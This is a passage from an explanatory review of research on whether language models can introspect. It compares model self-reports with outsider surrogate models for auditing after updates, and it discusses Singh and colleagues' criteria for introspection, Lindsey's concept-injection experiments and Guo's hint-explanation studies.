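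After ordinary fine-tuning, reports of natural values were accurate, but many didn't follow the replaced values. For signals in late layers, reports matched the replaced values no better than chance unless the signal came at the end of the text. With the adapters switched off during reading, reports were at chance even for early layers, so keeping the target fixed seems to have prevented the model from linking the signal to the report. Reports followed the replaced values much better when the team also replaced values during training and required the model to report the new ones, with a penalty to limit drift.

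These are single signals in small models, and a model's final answer may be easier for it to report than one neuron's activity. But the experiment shows that an accurate self-report can rely entirely on clues in the text, which an outsider could learn to use too. Cross-prediction tests whether an outsider predicts the target as well as the target predicts itself, while replacing internal values tests whether the report depends on the state it describes.

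### What an update does to a surrogate

A surrogate trained on a target's old outputs has no information about later changes to the target. Suppose an update changes the answer on 20% of prompts, and the surrogate correctly predicts 90% of the unchanged answers but only 10% of the changed ones. Its overall accuracy falls from about 90% to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74%. Most of its errors are now on prompts the update affected, which are probably the ones an auditor most wants to check.

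Guo and colleagues ran an extreme version of this. While training Qwen to explain its reactions to hints, they also taught it answers to nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen". Although they gave it no explanations for these questions, it was 90.5% accurate at explaining how a hint would affect its answers to them, and 79.8% accurate on nonsense questions it had never seen. A Qwen trained to explain the hint questions, but not taught the nonsense answers, did no better than chance at explaining the model that had learned them.

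The team also tried more realistic updates, mixing in real conversations with chatbots, unusually warm replies, ordinary web text or blunt refusals. In all four cases, the updated model explained itself better than a model without the extra training explained it.

An outsider can make up for much of this by collecting new records after each update and retraining the surrogate. None of these experiments tested how many new records that would take. If a model's self-predictions adjust to changes in its behaviour without new labels, they take less work to keep up to date.

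If a surrogate that hasn't been updated suddenly becomes less accurate, the target has probably changed. A self-report that always follows current behaviour doesn't reveal such a change unless someone has kept the old reports to compare it with.

### Is it introspection?

Song, Lederman and colleagues set a strict test for privileged access, which they define by the amount of computation required. As Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) summarise it in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, a model must be more reliable about itself than any process that is available to a third party and needs no more computation.

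Whether self-simulation passes the test depends on what the third party can use. Someone who can run the target can give it "Near the summits of Mount" and read the answer. This takes no more computation than asking the longer hypothetical question, and at temperature 0 it is almost always right, whereas the 2024 models predicted themselves correctly only about half the time. For someone who has only records of the target's outputs, the target may well be the more reliable source. But the test covers any process, and the 2024 experiment tried only one kind of surrogate.

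Singh and colleagues set two conditions. The first is privileged access, which they define as a report that depends on internal states beyond what the input alone reveals. They show that some experiments fail to establish this. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues, models learned to predict labels that the researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, before the model had processed them in context, and these did at least as well as the models, so the models might have used only the text.

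Their second condition is *second-order computation*, which means the model must have a representation about one of its other representations, such as "my answer was a guess". Singh and colleagues compare this to reflection, a feature of some programming languages that lets a program obtain and act on descriptions of the values in its memory, as well as use the values themselves. Merely using internal states is not considered introspection, since every language model does that, even to judge whether a review is positive.

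They argue that self-simulation meets the first condition but not the second. In the Fuji example, the model has to represent "Fuji" and then "u", but it doesn't have to represent that it would output "Fuji".

Lindsey requires something similar, an internal representation of the state itself, and acknowledges that his experiments don't show this directly. He inserted a pattern representing a concept, such as text in capital letters, into the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when he injected it at a suitable layer and strength. Lindsey thinks this is indirect evidence of such a representation, because saying that a thought is present takes a step beyond mentioning the concept.

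Singh and colleagues reply that the models may have detected only that something was unusual. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with nothing injected. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. The team couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models, because nobody outside Anthropic can inject concepts into them. They add that even a model that passed their test might not meet the second condition, since a simple rule that responds to altered activations could also pass.

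There are good reasons to count self-simulation as introspection. Binder and colleagues deliberately define introspection without specifying how a model arrives at a fact about itself, so a simulated answer can qualify. Singh and colleagues also note that philosophers disagree about introspection in humans. On one view, people answer "Do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true, without inspecting a belief. A model that works out an answer to find out what it would say is doing something quite similar. Singh and colleagues accept that such views are easier to satisfy, and they criticise the stronger claim that models have a special capacity to inspect their own states.

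Other researchers avoid the dispute by claiming less. Guo and colleagues use "introspection" only for reports that match a model's own outputs, and make no claim about metacognitive awareness. Li asks for self-consistency, meaning that a model accurately describes its own behaviour or internal mechanisms. This standard is more useful to an auditor who wants to forecast behaviour, because producing a forecast by simulation doesn't make it less accurate.

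The second condition matters more for claims that a model is aware of its own states. Singh and colleagues would look for a self-monitoring process that researchers can separate from the one that produces the answer. Guo's activation experiment found nearly the opposite. In the model whose explanations followed its behaviour best, the activations that changed its answers also changed its explanations. That overlap is a reason to trust such a model's predictions when its behaviour changes, but it isn't evidence of a separate monitoring process.
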